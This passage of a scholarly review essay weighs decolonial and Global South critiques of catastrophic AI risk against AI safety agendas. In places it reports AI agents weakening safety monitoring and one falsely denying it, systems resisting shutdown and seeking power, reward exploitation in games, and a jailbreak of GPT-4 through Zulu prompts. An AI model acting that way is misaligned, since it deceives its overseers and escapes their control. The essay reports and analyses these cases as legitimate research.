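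- *Rationalism* here means a community around the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky that tries to reason and decide better.
- *Effective altruism* uses evidence and reason to do as much good as possible.
- *Longtermism* gives the far future great weight in ethics.

Torres, a former longtermist, explains the link to eugenics in Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a conversation with Gebru. Early eugenicists wanted to improve the human stock through selective breeding. Some then asked why they should stop at better humans if they could create a superior species, and this idea became transhumanism. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word in the 1950s, later served as president of Britain's Eugenics Society. Torres connects transhumanism to existential risk through Nick Bostrom, who took part in the Extropian movement and helped found longtermism.

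Even if the history is right, it doesn't follow that AI poses no catastrophic risk. Ronald Fisher, a committed eugenicist, developed the randomised experiment and much of the significance testing that Hoes and Gilardi rely on, and his eugenics doesn't make their results less reliable. The fear of uncontrolled machines also has other sources. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960, about three decades before the Extropians organised, that people had better be sure a machine's purpose is the one they really want.

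Torres doesn't draw that conclusion either. In *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, published in Truthdig in October 2025, Torres agrees with Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares that an uncontrollable superintelligence would probably kill everyone. Torres thinks such a system is a long way off, and that nobody will ever be able to control one. Yudkowsky and Soares think the control problem can be solved in principle and want to halt development until it is, whereas Torres wants a permanent ban.

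The movement's origins do matter for the other conclusion, that people should be careful about trusting its judgement. A reader can check a proof or an experiment without knowing who produced it. Hoes and Gilardi cite a survey in which machine-learning researchers gave a median estimate of 5 percent for the chance that AI ends in something like extinction. Such an estimate is a personal judgement, so it makes sense to ask what the person making it hopes for and fears.

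These origins also affect definitions. Bostrom's definition of existential risk includes a permanent loss of potential. A world that bans superintelligence forever might therefore qualify as an existential catastrophe, because it would never reach the future transhumanists hope for, though Torres thinks it would be the safest world available. Torres also points out that Yudkowsky would count posthuman descendants as "humanity", so our species could disappear without what he would call human extinction. A diplomat who signs a text on existential risk probably means that people like us should survive, so it is worth checking that the experts who advise on it mean the same.

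Critics of the paper mostly object to its grouping of different ideologies together. Ozy Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, accepts that people in Silicon Valley share unspoken assumptions, much as Republicans and Democrats both take voting for granted. But many effective altruists worry about AI without being transhumanists, and Brennan thinks the real disagreement with Torres is about facts. People who expect AI to threaten human survival within 30 years will prioritize it, while others may prioritize climate change.

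Vilaça (2026), writing from Rio de Janeiro, makes a similar objection in *Between Human Extinction and the Extinction of Good Arguments*. He says that Torres commits a fallacy of composition by treating what is true of some members of a group as true of all, and uses "eugenics" as a label that discredits opponents before anyone has examined their arguments. Vilaça has a personal stake, since Torres had associated "digital eugenics" with an article that Vilaça co-wrote. Although he rejects the TESCREAL argument, he also thinks that superintelligence gets too much attention. He and the philosopher Nicholas Agar have argued that it is a "charismatic" threat, vivid enough to make people overlook others.

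Bundling can also produce plain mistakes about politics. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) write that Vice-President JD Vance's ties to the investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen helped move the existential-risk agenda to the centre of American policy. But Andreessen is one of that agenda's fiercest opponents. As Brennan notes, he thinks that delaying AI causes deaths that AI could have prevented. Andreessen and Yudkowsky may share a picture of the distant future, but they want regulators to do opposite things.

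Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, traces the fear to religion instead. Thelot argues that warnings about superintelligence follow the Christian story, in which a fallen world passes through tribulation and judgement to paradise. Thelot mentions more than 200 failed predictions of the end of the world and concludes that the AI warnings matter less for policy than as an expression of old anxieties. The resemblance is real, but warnings about nuclear war follow much the same pattern, so it doesn't show that the AI warnings are wrong. The failed predictions are also poor evidence, because nobody would survive to record a correct one. Thelot's question about who would be saved is better, since people who describe an AI paradise seldom explain how a family in Kibera would come to share in it.

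### Is AI only pattern prediction?

Couldry has said that AI is "neither intelligent nor artificial". In his 2025 interview with Alves and Morato, he explained that it is probabilistic prediction from patterns in vast datasets, and that it depends on people who label and check the data. He worries that society will redefine intelligence and knowledge to suit the companies that sell the predictions. He doesn't mention catastrophic risk there, so it would be unfair to list him among those who deny it. But his description is the usual starting point for people who do:

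1. AI systems only predict patterns in data that people have produced.
2. Such a system can't discover anything new or act against the wishes of the people who run it.
3. It would have to do both to escape human control and cause a catastrophe.
4. So AI can't cause a catastrophe in that way.

If sound, this argument would refute part of the risk, but not the risk of misuse, because an AI system doesn't have to be intelligent to help someone kill people. Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which researchers took an AI system built to design medicines and got it to propose thousands of possible chemical weapons, some potentially deadlier than any known.

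The first premise is out of date in one respect, because models trained on problems that software can check learn from their own successful attempts as well as from human text. The second premise has held up less well than the first.

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The Decoder reported that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. In November, according to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a central problem in the theory of computation open since the late 1970s. Nobody had these answers before, so they couldn't have been in the training data. People who say the models are predicting patterns may be right about the mechanism, but we can no longer infer much from that about what the models can't do.

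AI agents have also acted in ways their makers didn't want. ABC News reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had described two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI thought this might be harmless over-persistence, but said it had no satisfying explanation.

In *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, Newport discusses a better-known incident, the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He blames OpenAI's irresponsible behaviour, which he attributes largely to its commitment to futurist ideas, and sees the attack as more a sign of "cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk". He is right that an attack on one company is far from the end of the world. But his conclusion is about how bad the consequences were, so it doesn't address the second premise,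 which is about what AI systems can do. After this attack, critics can no longer say that these systems never act against their makers' wishes.

Other sceptics assume that AI would have to be conscious to pose a catastrophic risk. Bareis and colleagues reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support, including several that tie loss of control to machines becoming sentient or self-aware. Their criticism of those papers is fair, but the case for worrying doesn't depend on sentience. A system can't finish its task if someone switches it off, so a capable enough system has a reason to avoid being switched off, whatever the task is. The review also covers only papers listed in two academic databases by September 2024, and it leaves out the preprints and company reports where much of the technical evidence appears.

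Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, gave a different reason for doubt in 2024. Swoboda and colleagues quote her as saying that she doesn't believe a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values. This is reassuring only if intelligence brings concern for others with it, and many intelligent people have shown little such concern.

The most durable version of the capability argument concerns AI's physical dependence on people. In 2023 the neuroscientist Blake Richards and his co-authors argued that an AI needs people for electricity, chips and repairs, so it would have good reason to keep them alive until machines could run the whole economy. Swoboda and colleagues reply that a superintelligence could earn money in financial markets and persuade or trick people into helping it, but this assumes abilities that no system has yet shown. However, an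 AI would need a fully automated economy only to survive without people, and it could help cause a pandemic long before such an economy existed.

At the end of 2025, sceptics could also say that nobody had observed an AI system repeatedly improving itself without human direction. That was still true a year later, although AI was by then doing a growing share of the laboratories' research. So sceptics can no longer use the capability argument to claim that systems of this kind cannot become dangerous, only to dispute how far they are from being dangerous.

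### Has the catastrophe already happened?

Singh and Vale wrote the essay *Existentially Adverse Outcomes from AI in the Global South* for the AI Now Institute, an American research group. They argue that discussions of existential risk usually cover only the hazard, such as a superintelligence or an asteroid. How badly a hazard hurts people also depends on how exposed and vulnerable they are. They conclude that AI already threatens some Southern populations with military, economic and environmental harm "of equivalent magnitude and moral significance" to the imagined catastrophe.

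The point about vulnerability is right, and disaster researchers have made it for decades. An earthquake that only cracks walls in Tokyo could flatten a poorer city. But the claim of equal magnitude needs evidence, and the essay's evidence is uneven and dates from 2021 or earlier.

Singh and Vale cite a UN report that autonomous weapons attacked retreating forces in Libya, but the report didn't establish that any of these weapons had killed someone without a human decision. They also cite a 2012 study of civilian deaths, but it concerns American drones that people flew by remote control. Their case is stronger today. In 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported that Israel's army had used an AI system to mark tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspected militants, though the army denied that software chose its targets.

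Some of these critics expected chatbots to replace call-centre workers in the Philippines and threaten the survival of people who had no other income. The industry grew from about 1.3 million workers in 2020 to about 1.8 million in 2024, by its trade association's count. That growth doesn't show what the much better systems of 2026 will do. But mass unemployment, terrible as it would be, would still leave a government able to respond, unlike extinction.

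They point to environmental damage from mining and from electronic waste that rich countries send to poor ones. The damage is serious, but, as with cobalt and copper, it is hard to say how much of it is due to AI.

None of this threatens the existence of a large population, though it could threaten that of a small one. If a mine poisons the only river on a people's land and they scatter to the cities, their language and way of life may die out, even though most of them survive. Whether that counts as an existential risk depends partly on the definition, and the usual one concerns humanity as a whole.

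Singh and Vale also use Bostrom's own categories against him. One of his types of existential catastrophe is "flawed realisation", in which humanity reaches technological maturity in a way that is dismally and irremediably flawed. They say that avoiding a hostile superintelligence in a way that causes ecological collapse and widespread misery in the South should count as flawed realisation. It would if the misery were permanent. If later generations could end it, the outcome would be a very great injustice but would fall outside Bostrom's definition.

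Researchers on existential risk have come to agree in part with the critics. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that present-day AI, without being superintelligent, could increase the danger from other known sources. Loi and colleagues describe one way this could happen, in which human rights violations weaken democracies, the weakened democracies fail to cooperate, and nobody can then deal with a threat to everyone. If this is plausible, some present harms count as existential dangers for reasons a longtermist would accept.

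Indigenous scholars make a deeper version of the argument. Kyle Whyte, a Potawatomi philosopher in the United States, wrote in 2018 that some Indigenous people already live in what their ancestors would have considered a dystopia. Settlers had taken their lands, destroyed the plants and animals they lived with, and removed their children to boarding schools. Audra Mitchell and Aadita Chaudhury drew on Indigenous and Black writers in a 2020 article about predictions of the end of the world. They argued that white authors tend to mistake the end of their own dominance for the end of humanity, and to overlook the peoples whose worlds conquest and slavery had already ended. Whyte was writing about climate change, and Mitchell and Chaudhury about apocalyptic visions in general, so applying their arguments to AI extends their work. Silva and Oduro apply the argument to AI directly when they call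 anti-Blackness catastrophic.

This history doesn't make a future catastrophe less likely and is, if anything, evidence that one can happen. People who had managed their own affairs for centuries met strangers with better weapons and different aims, and lost control of their future within a few generations. A Potawatomi reader may find that easier to believe than a Californian does. Human extinction would differ in one important way, because it would leave no survivors to rebuild and no descendants to write about it, as Whyte does about his people's apocalypse.

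Whyte's work mainly challenges what people do about the danger. He has warned that powerful people often use claims of an unprecedented emergency to override those in their way, as governments have done when they flooded Indigenous land for dams. Similarly, a government that believed it was in a race to build safe superintelligence first might take land and water for data centres without asking the people who live there. That is a good reason to insist on consent even in an emergency, but it has no bearing on whether the emergency is real.

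### Which arguments would refute the risk?

| Argument | What follows if it is sound | Does it refute catastrophic risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Distraction | Governments and funders should spend more on present harm | No |
| Origins | People should trust the movement's estimates and definitions less | No |
| Capability | AI can't escape human control | Yes for loss of control, no for misuse |
| Redefinition | The list of catastrophes should include some that are already under way | No, it adds to the list |

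The redefinition argument even makes it harder to reject catastrophic risk, because anyone who says today's AI already threatens whole populations can't easily deny that more powerful AI would too. Singh and Vale come close to this inconsistency when they end by calling far-off apocalypses a distraction.

A scholar who wants to refute the risk of losing control therefore has to argue about machines. Lawfare's review of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, identifies three questions that the book leaves open: how hard it is to align an AI system with human aims, whether a misaligned system would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. A convincing answer to either of the first two could show that the danger is small. Decolonial theory offers little on those two but more on the third, because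 in the years before such a system arrives, governments and companies decide who carries the risk.

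## Which scholars accept catastrophic AI risk, and on what terms?

African AI safety researchers start by asking who carries the risk. They accept that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and some say it could lead to human extinction, but they also object to foreign control of data and computing, much as Kwet and Birhane do. A philosopher in the United States and an engineer at IBM have reached partly similar positions through different arguments.

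### An African agenda for AI safety

Segun and colleagues, 25 researchers mostly at African universities and policy centres, published their agenda in August 2025. In their summary they name "data-colonial dependency" as one of the continent's distinctive risks, alongside election deepfakes, scarce computing power, lost jobs and climate damage. In the main text they use the term digital colonialism instead, which is more accurate because their examples, such as Huawei's plan to spend $430 million on African data centres, concern who owns the infrastructure.

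One of these researchers, Rachel Adams, works in both literatures. She wrote *The New Empire of AI* (2024), a book on AI and global inequality, and an earlier article on whether AI can be decolonised. Segun and colleagues cite the book when they say that frontier AI endangers everyone but will harm some people more than others.

Segun and colleagues keep the three categories of the International AI Safety Report but move some of the contents. The report's experts, led by Bengio, treated the concentration of AI in a few countries as a systemic risk, while Segun and colleagues put dependence on American and Chinese companies under malicious use. They cite a 2020 allegation that China spied on the African Union's headquarters through cameras, which China denied.

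The African agenda also moves loss of control from malfunctions, where the International AI Safety Report lists it, to malicious use. The phrase appears only in a heading, "Risks of militarization, abuse and loss of control". The text below it covers drones that kill civilians by accident, armed groups that might capture AI-equipped weapons from bases in Nigeria or Mali, and terrorists who use AI for propaganda. It does not discuss AI systems that resist the people running them.

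Segun and colleagues accept catastrophic AI risk in principle but spend almost all their pages on other topics. They include existential risk in their definition of AI safety and mention in a footnote that systems might deceive their makers as they grow more capable.

Their best-known figure, from an index that Adams and others produced, is that only 11 of the 41 African states measured (26.8 percent) showed any concrete activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability. The standard was low, since one piece of evidence from a government or a private group was enough. Kenya was the only country with evidence of all three kinds the index looked for, and part of its score came from a plan that calls for a future plan. Data collection ended in November 2023, the month of the Bletchley summit, so the figure is a reasonable starting point for measuring progress but weak evidence about African policy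 in late 2026.

The agenda has five points:

1. Governments should base AI policy on human rights, with legal safeguards and a say for the communities affected.
2. Africa should have its own AI Safety Institute, which would test local models, study regional risks and seek enough computing power to evaluate frontier models.
3. Schools, universities and campaign groups should teach the public and officials about AI and its dangers.
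4. Researchers should build an early-warning system for deepfakes and organised disinformation, with tests in more than 25 African languages.
5. The African Union should hold a yearly forum, with a mandate of at least ten years, that reports on incidents and bargains collectively with technology companies.

Only the institute would directly address dangerous capabilities in frontier models. The early-warning system, for example, could stop a false rumour in Oromo from starting a riot, but it wouldn't detect a model that can help design a virus. The institute would need computing power that Africa lacks. Segun and colleagues put the continent's share of the world's supercomputers at less than 1 percent.

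The second point was partly addressed soon afterwards. On 17 September 2025, Research ICT Africa lamented in *African perspectives are missing from AI safety* (2025) that the continent had no dedicated institute. Eleven days later, the University of Cape Town and Adams's Global Center on AI Governance launched an African Hub on AI Safety, Peace, and Security, according to TechAfrica News' *University of Cape Town Launches Landmark African Hub for AI Safety* (2025). But the hub doesn't have the authority of a body created by African governments.

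### Why countries without frontier models should care

Cecil Abungu, a Kenyan legal scholar who also worked on the agenda, had already helped make a fuller case for taking the most extreme dangers seriously. Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024), in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, define such AI as systems that match or beat people at economically valuable tasks. They expected it within five to ten years. Their argument has three steps:

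1. People in the Global South will feel the effects, because useful software spreads everywhere.
2. Their countries have less capacity to absorb a shock, since many have weak courts, recurring wars and economies that depend on cheap labour.
3. They have almost no control over how companies develop the technology, and rules at home won't keep it out.

So these countries should try to influence development while there is still time. Abungu and colleagues propose expert groups specifically on highly capable AI, policies that address it by name, and coalitions to pressure the leading companies and Western governments.

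They apply the argument to six dangers. Companies in rich countries could automate work they now send abroad, removing the main advantage of low-wage countries. Outside powers could give armed groups AI weapons that the groups can't build themselves, and are already accused of sending drones to both sides in Sudan. An autocrat might prefer machines to soldiers because a machine is less likely to refuse, on grounds of conscience, to fire on a crowd. That last point shows how the risks interact, since it assumes the autocrat can control the machine.

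The evidence for the fourth danger, manipulation, is weaker. Abungu and colleagues cite surveys in which people in countries such as Brazil, India and South Africa trust AI more than people in rich countries do, and add that lower levels of education make people easier to deceive. Arora reads similar surveys as a sign that people have good reasons for hope. High trust could support either interpretation, and the surveys don't show whether the people who trust AI most are the ones it misleads.

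They draw directly on decolonial studies for the fifth, the subordination of Southern cultures. Companies, they argue, train chatbots mostly on Western text and then correct them using feedback that reflects the values of whoever gives it. They think adjusting a finished model with local data would not change the basic outlook reflected in its answers.

The last danger is mass death from a misaligned system. Abungu and colleagues give the usual account, in which a capable system with a faulty goal resists being switched off and may also gather resources and seek power. They see small-scale signs of misalignment in programs that won games by exploiting glitches, and say it could lead to human extinction.

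They add two moral reasons. The first is that mass death in the South would be especially unjust if it came from technology that mainly benefits the North. The second is that extinction would violate a duty to future generations. They find this duty in the traditions of many Southern peoples, such as southern African communities. Longtermists reach a similar conclusion by multiplying probabilities by future lives, a method many critics distrust. The duty to descendants doesn't depend on that calculation or come from Silicon Valley.

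The step about control is the strongest. Kenya could stop Worldcoin because the company had staff and equipment in Nairobi, but a chatbot run from a foreign data centre has neither there. Abungu and colleagues point out that people can get around even China's internet firewall. But they go too far in suggesting that no Southern regulator had investigated the use of AI. In July 2024 Brazil's data protection authority ordered Meta to stop training AI on Brazilians' posts, although it lifted the order about two months later. Even without a firewall, a government can also refuse to buy a system for its own ministries until somebody has tested it.

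Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo (2025), in *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa*, name human extinction as a possible result of advanced AI. They propose that the Africa AI Council, which a summit in Kigali endorsed in April 2025, convene an expert working group and then create a permanent regional task force. The task force would check whether models meet safety standards and help each country set up its own unit. National AI governance plans often allow a year or two for this, which Wiaterek et al. consider too slow. They want "sovereign" capacity, meaning less reliance on foreign experts.

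Their best example is that testers got OpenAI's GPT-4 to give advice on terrorism by asking in Zulu. An ethics researcher would see a company that had neglected Zulu speakers, and a safety researcher would see a weakness that anyone with translation software could exploit. Testing models properly in African languages would help with both problems, so even a laboratory concerned only with catastrophe has a reason to hire Zulu speakers.

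Wiaterek and colleagues are less accurate about Africa's exclusion from the international network of safety institutes, because Kenya belongs to it. Philip Thigo, the government envoy who represented Kenya there, later spoke at a February 2026 roundtable on safe AI for Africa. Digital Watch's *Toward Collective Action* (2026) summarises his warning about systems that extract African data, create dependence and perpetuate "digital neocolonialism". Jonathan Shock, a scholar who leads the AI programme at the University of Cape Town, stressed disinformation around elections. Both used a discussion of safety to talk about harms already under way.

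In its *Submission to the UN Call for Written Input*, the Global Center on AI Governance likewise both asks the Global Dialogue for an explicit theme on structural inequality and supports safety testing in the Global South.

Campaigners elsewhere make related demands. In *Bridging the International AI Governance Divide*, written before the Paris summit of February 2025, Podar, Baffour and colleagues asked rich countries to help set up safety institutes in the South and to work for a moratorium on lethal autonomous weapons. They wrote it for Encode, a youth network founded in the United States, with chapters in countries including India, Bangladesh, Uzbekistan, Ghana and Nigeria. They compare weak AI rules to the toxic waste trade of the 1980s, when companies shipped waste to countries with lax laws until governments agreed on the Basel Convention. In the Spanish-speaking world, the Observatorio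 de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales has studied AI alongside pandemics and threats to the food supply.

### Catastrophe by accumulation

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two hypotheses about how AI could cause an existential catastrophe. The usual one, which it calls the decisive hypothesis, is that catastrophe comes in a single event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. The accumulative hypothesis is that many smaller disruptions, each of which might look like an ordinary problem of AI ethics, weaken a society's ability to recover until some event causes an irreversible collapse.

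Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, illustrates this with an imagined chain of events in 2040:

1. Personalised propaganda and deepfakes have made it almost impossible to tell what is true, so people no longer trust officials or the news.
2. Governments and companies watch nearly everyone, and many people stop speaking openly.
3. Automation has removed almost 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, while automated trading has made markets unstable. The world economy has split into an American and a Chinese bloc, and smaller countries must join one or face isolation.
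4. Attackers use AI to shut down power grids on three continents at once.
5. Markets crash, and hospitals and communications fail. People riot, and old disinformation makes it harder to restore order.
6. Each government is too busy with its own crisis to help the others. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation doesn't recover.

The first three steps make the fourth fatal. In a healthier world, it would have meant a terrible month. The chain involves no superintelligence, and nobody intends the final result.

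To illustrate the threshold with invented numbers, suppose a score measures the largest shock a country can survive. Country A starts at 100 and country B at 75, and AI lowers both scores by 5 a year. In the first year, either country could survive an attack of size 50. After six years, the same attack would destroy B, whose score has fallen to 45. A's score doesn't fall that low until the eleventh year. A decisive catastrophe would be more like a shock of 500, which neither country could have survived even at the start.

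The example also shows why structural harm and catastrophe should be studied together. A historian could help explain B's lower starting score, which might come from debt, poor hospitals or institutions that colonial rulers built to extract wealth. A safety researcher could estimate the size of the attack, but neither could predict the collapse alone. Yet people in the field often treat the two as separate. Kasirzadeh quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI who left Google in 2023 to speak about AI's dangers, as saying that Gebru's concerns were not "existentially serious". If the accumulative hypothesis is right, some of those concerns could be existentially serious.

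Kasirzadeh wants governments to prepare for both decisive and accumulative catastrophes. Decisive risks call for central control of the most advanced systems, somewhat like the control of nuclear weapons. Accumulative risks call for many bodies that each monitor one sector and share findings, as financial regulators do when looking for weaknesses across banks.

One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more connected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. This explains why a collapse might spread but not why it would be permanent. The pandemic is also an awkward example because the world recovered from it. Connection can also help with recovery, since a country that has lost its harvest can import food.

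A second objection is that nobody can track so many interacting causes. Kasirzadeh answers that the world is that complicated and that a simpler model would leave out real dangers. That is fair, but the theory has no threshold yet for how much damage is too much, and without one almost any harm can look like a step towards collapse. Researchers would at least have to state their assumptions to build the computer simulations that Kasirzadeh recommends as the next step.

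Kasirzadeh doesn't discuss colonialism in this paper, but one of its sources on surveillance is a study of self-censorship in Uganda and Zimbabwe, and Kasirzadeh has written with Shakir Mohamed, a co-author of *Decolonial AI*, about how generative AI can wrong people as knowers. A decolonial scholar could accept the accumulative hypothesis and still worry about how people will use it. The trauma of 144 content moderators in Nairobi probably brings the world no closer to collapse, so it would be ignored if present harms mattered only as causes of extinction. Kasirzadeh doesn't claim that present harms matter only in this way, and says that not every social risk has existential implications, but a funder with a narrower interest might draw that conclusion.

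### Alignment without a single morality

Kush Varshney, a computer scientist at IBM, accepts that developers should align AI with human values but rejects letting a few companies choose those values for everybody. *Decolonial AI Alignment* (Varshney, 2023) adds "moral absolutism" to the ways AI can be colonial. Colonisers replaced other peoples' ideas of right and wrong with their own, and he thinks companies repeat this when they train a model to be helpful, harmless and honest without asking "harmless to whom?".

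He identifies three parts of the problem. Companies that offer a model only through their own servers don't let users change its values in any deep way. They start from Western moral theories that look for universal rules. And they express values as written instructions, although many cultures teach morality through stories, dance or ritual.

His alternative comes from Hindu philosophy, which distinguishes common duties from duties that depend on a person's situation, called *viśeṣa-dharma*. Not harming living things is a common duty, but a soldier may kill an enemy in battle. Telling the truth is also a common duty, but a doctor may lie to protect a patient from shock. Varshney thinks AI needs both kinds of duty, and that the people who will use a system should supply the situational ones.

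The technical design is practical. Retraining a large model costs too much for most communities, but low-rank adaptation leaves the model unchanged and trains a much smaller set of numbers to add to it. A clinic, a school and a temple could each make an add-on and store it in an open library, and a controller would choose which add-ons to apply to each question. Jacaranda Health had already done something similar in East Africa when it trained Meta's Llama 2 further on Swahili text and on questions about health and farming. Its work is also evidence against Abungu and colleagues' doubts about local adjustment, though even when a model writes good Swahili, its answers can still reflect Californian opinions.

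As with ubuntu, the weak point is deciding who speaks for the community. When its members disagree, the controller has to pick one set of values or blend them, and whoever writes an add-on has power over the people it advises. People have also used duties that depend on a person's station to justify caste. Varshney acknowledges this criticism and condemns Hindu nationalists who misuse decolonial arguments, but he doesn't explain how the design would protect a Dalit (a member of the groups at the bottom of the caste order) from an add-on written by members of a higher caste.

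The scholars disagree about universal human rights, a common protection. Segun and colleagues make human rights the foundation of their plan. Varshney cites the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as an example of moral universalism that is open to the charge of coloniality, and criticises Anthropic for using it in the constitution that guides its model Claude. In January 2026 Anthropic replaced that constitution with one that gives reasons for most of its guidance and keeps firm rules for some high-stakes cases. The change partly answers his complaint about commandments, although Anthropic still writes the text.

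Varshney wants AI that doesn't lead humanity to extinction, "as remote a possibility as that seems", but he rejects the argument that open models with few controls are too dangerous. He calls that argument paternalistic and says that dismantling such arguments is itself a decolonial act. He relies partly on other researchers' judgement in 2023 that open models added very little risk. That judgement depends on what models can do, so researchers need to recheck it with each generation.

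His two layers suggest a compromise, because a ban on helping anyone commit mass murder would fit easily among the common duties. But he also says that users of an open model can undo its alignment, and gives an example of someone doing so, so his theory offers no way to enforce the ban.

### Northern money and Northern categories

A critic could say that much of this work repeats the Northern safety agenda under African names, and there is evidence for this. Abungu was studying at Cambridge and was affiliated with its Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and one of his co-authors worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford. Segun and colleagues borrow their categories from a report that the British government commissioned. Their paper has no funding statement, but one of them works for Canada's International Development Research Centre, and AI4D, a research programme supported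 by Canadian and British public money, lists the paper among its outputs. According to AI4D's *Launch of the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security*, a senior British official welcomed the hub at its opening as a possible "centre of gravity" for African-led research.

The reasons Northern institutions give for including the South can also sound self-interested. Adan, who later helped write the African agenda, wrote *The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions* for the Oxford centre shortly before the Bletchley summit. Adan told policymakers in rich countries that including the South early would secure its cooperation later and keep China from filling the gap. Adan also called exclusion unethical, but made that argument last. Png would recognise the danger that governments invited for such reasons will attend but have little influence.

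Northern safety institutes do not seem to have dictated the African agenda, since it would presumably then have given more space to loss of control. Its researchers gave that phrase a different meaning and filled the categories with election deepfakes, electronic waste and dependence on American and Chinese firms. Abungu and colleagues follow the Northern account of misalignment much more closely, but they put it last of six and add their own moral reasons. Northern influence is easier to see in the remedies. Segun and colleagues want an institute like those in London and Washington, but a body that bargains over access and prices may better suit a continent with little computing power.

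Varshney has a different kind of interest, since his case for openness suits his employer, IBM. The company belongs to the AI Alliance, which promotes open models. He discloses this, and his argument still depends on whether communities would in fact gain control.

### Where the main works stand

The first five works in the table accept that AI could cause a catastrophe, but none says this danger should take priority over everything else. The sharper disagreement is about who should set the rules. "Silent" in the table means the work doesn't answer the question.

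| Work | Is the hazard real? | Should it come first? | Who should set the rules? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segun and colleagues | Yes, but almost silent on AI that escapes control | No; they give more space to present harms | African states together, with a say for affected communities |
| Abungu and colleagues | Yes, up to extinction | It needs attention now; silent on its rank among the six dangers | Southern coalitions should press companies and Western governments |
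| Wiaterek and colleagues | Yes, up to extinction | Silent on rank; safety should accompany adoption | International bodies in which Africa has its own experts |
| Kasirzadeh | Yes, by two routes | Equal attention to both routes | Central oversight of the most advanced AI and sector bodies for the rest; silent on North and South |
| Varshney | Possible but remote | No; AI should also avoid present harm | The communities that use each system |
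| Mohamed and colleagues, 2020 | Yes; they call the safety of human-level AI critical | They object to what the agenda leaves out | Researchers together with the people affected |
| Png, 2022 | Doesn't dismiss it | Southern concerns should join the list | Southern governments and affected people, with real power |
| Couldry, 2025 interview | Silent | Silent | Defends regulators against American pressure |
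| Gebru and Torres, 2024 | They mainly attack the motives behind the warnings | No | They distrust the movement that warns of extinction |
| Torres, 2025 | Yes, but a long way off | Serious enough for a permanent ban | Distrusts people who would accept posthuman successors |
| Singh and Vale | They call it far-off and today's harms equally grave | No | Their subject is the definition of risk |

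## Where do decolonial and safety proposals agree, and where do they conflict?

People who disagree about catastrophic risk can still want the same rules. In July 2026, the two Southern coalitions that called AI's development neocolonial also listed the remedies they wanted. By the end of November, safety researchers, AI companies and the British government had published their own proposals. Most of these would restrain the companies that build the most powerful models. The main dispute is whether more people should be able to build such models.

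### The five demands

In their joint statement, which CIPESA published in full, the coalitions ask the UN's Global Dialogue to commit to five things:

- *End AI extractivism.* Developers should follow the precautionary principle instead of moving fast and breaking things. The coalitions want a global minimum standard for decent work, and complain that international declarations play down harms such as discrimination by automated public services.
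- *Apply common but differentiated responsibilities.* In climate law, this principle means that all states share a duty, but those with more capacity and more responsibility for the problem must do more. The coalitions say that trade, tax and patent rules move wealth from South to North. They want global commitments to pay for locally led AI infrastructure and models in the South.
- *End corporate impunity.* Governments everywhere should suspend the sale and use of AI that seriously threatens human rights, including spyware, social scoring, autonomous weapons and systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other physical traits. They should also adopt a binding treaty on transnational corporations, which the UN agreed to negotiate in 2014.
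- *Govern data for equity.* Global rules on cross-border data flows should leave each country room to develop. Communities should have rights over how others reuse their non-personal data.
- *Build public compute.* A "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory, would link research centres through a central hub and give researchers from developing countries access to computing power. The coalitions point out that even open-source models often run on private infrastructure.

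None of the five demands concerns AI that escapes human control. The coalitions come closest to the catastrophic risks that safety advocates discuss when they address autonomous weapons.

Safety advocates propose different measures. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the principles for legislation that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put forward in November. Companies would have to assess risks, accept testing and audits, and give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Amodei also wants a speed limit to stop AI from fully taking over its own development, and a slower pace at the frontier generally. Other advocates have proposed licences for the largest training runs, legal liability, and controls on advanced chips and model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run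 the model.

| Coalitions' demand | Nearest safety proposal | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Precaution | Risk assessments and limits on frontier training | The coalitions mean rights, democracy and the environment; safety advocates mostly mean misuse and loss of control |
| Common but differentiated responsibilities | Stricter duties for the largest developers | The coalitions want funding for Southern AI |
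| An end to corporate impunity | Liability, outside evaluation and bans on some uses | The coalitions include harm to workers and the environment in supply chains |
| Fair data governance | Nothing close | Safety advocates seldom discuss who owns data |
| Public compute | A single secure international laboratory | The coalitions want many centres with wide access |

### Precaution, liability and bans

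The best-known version of the precautionary principle dates from the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio, where states agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a legal article on states' duty to regulate AI, says it is unclear whether the principle obliges states to act or only justifies action they choose to take.

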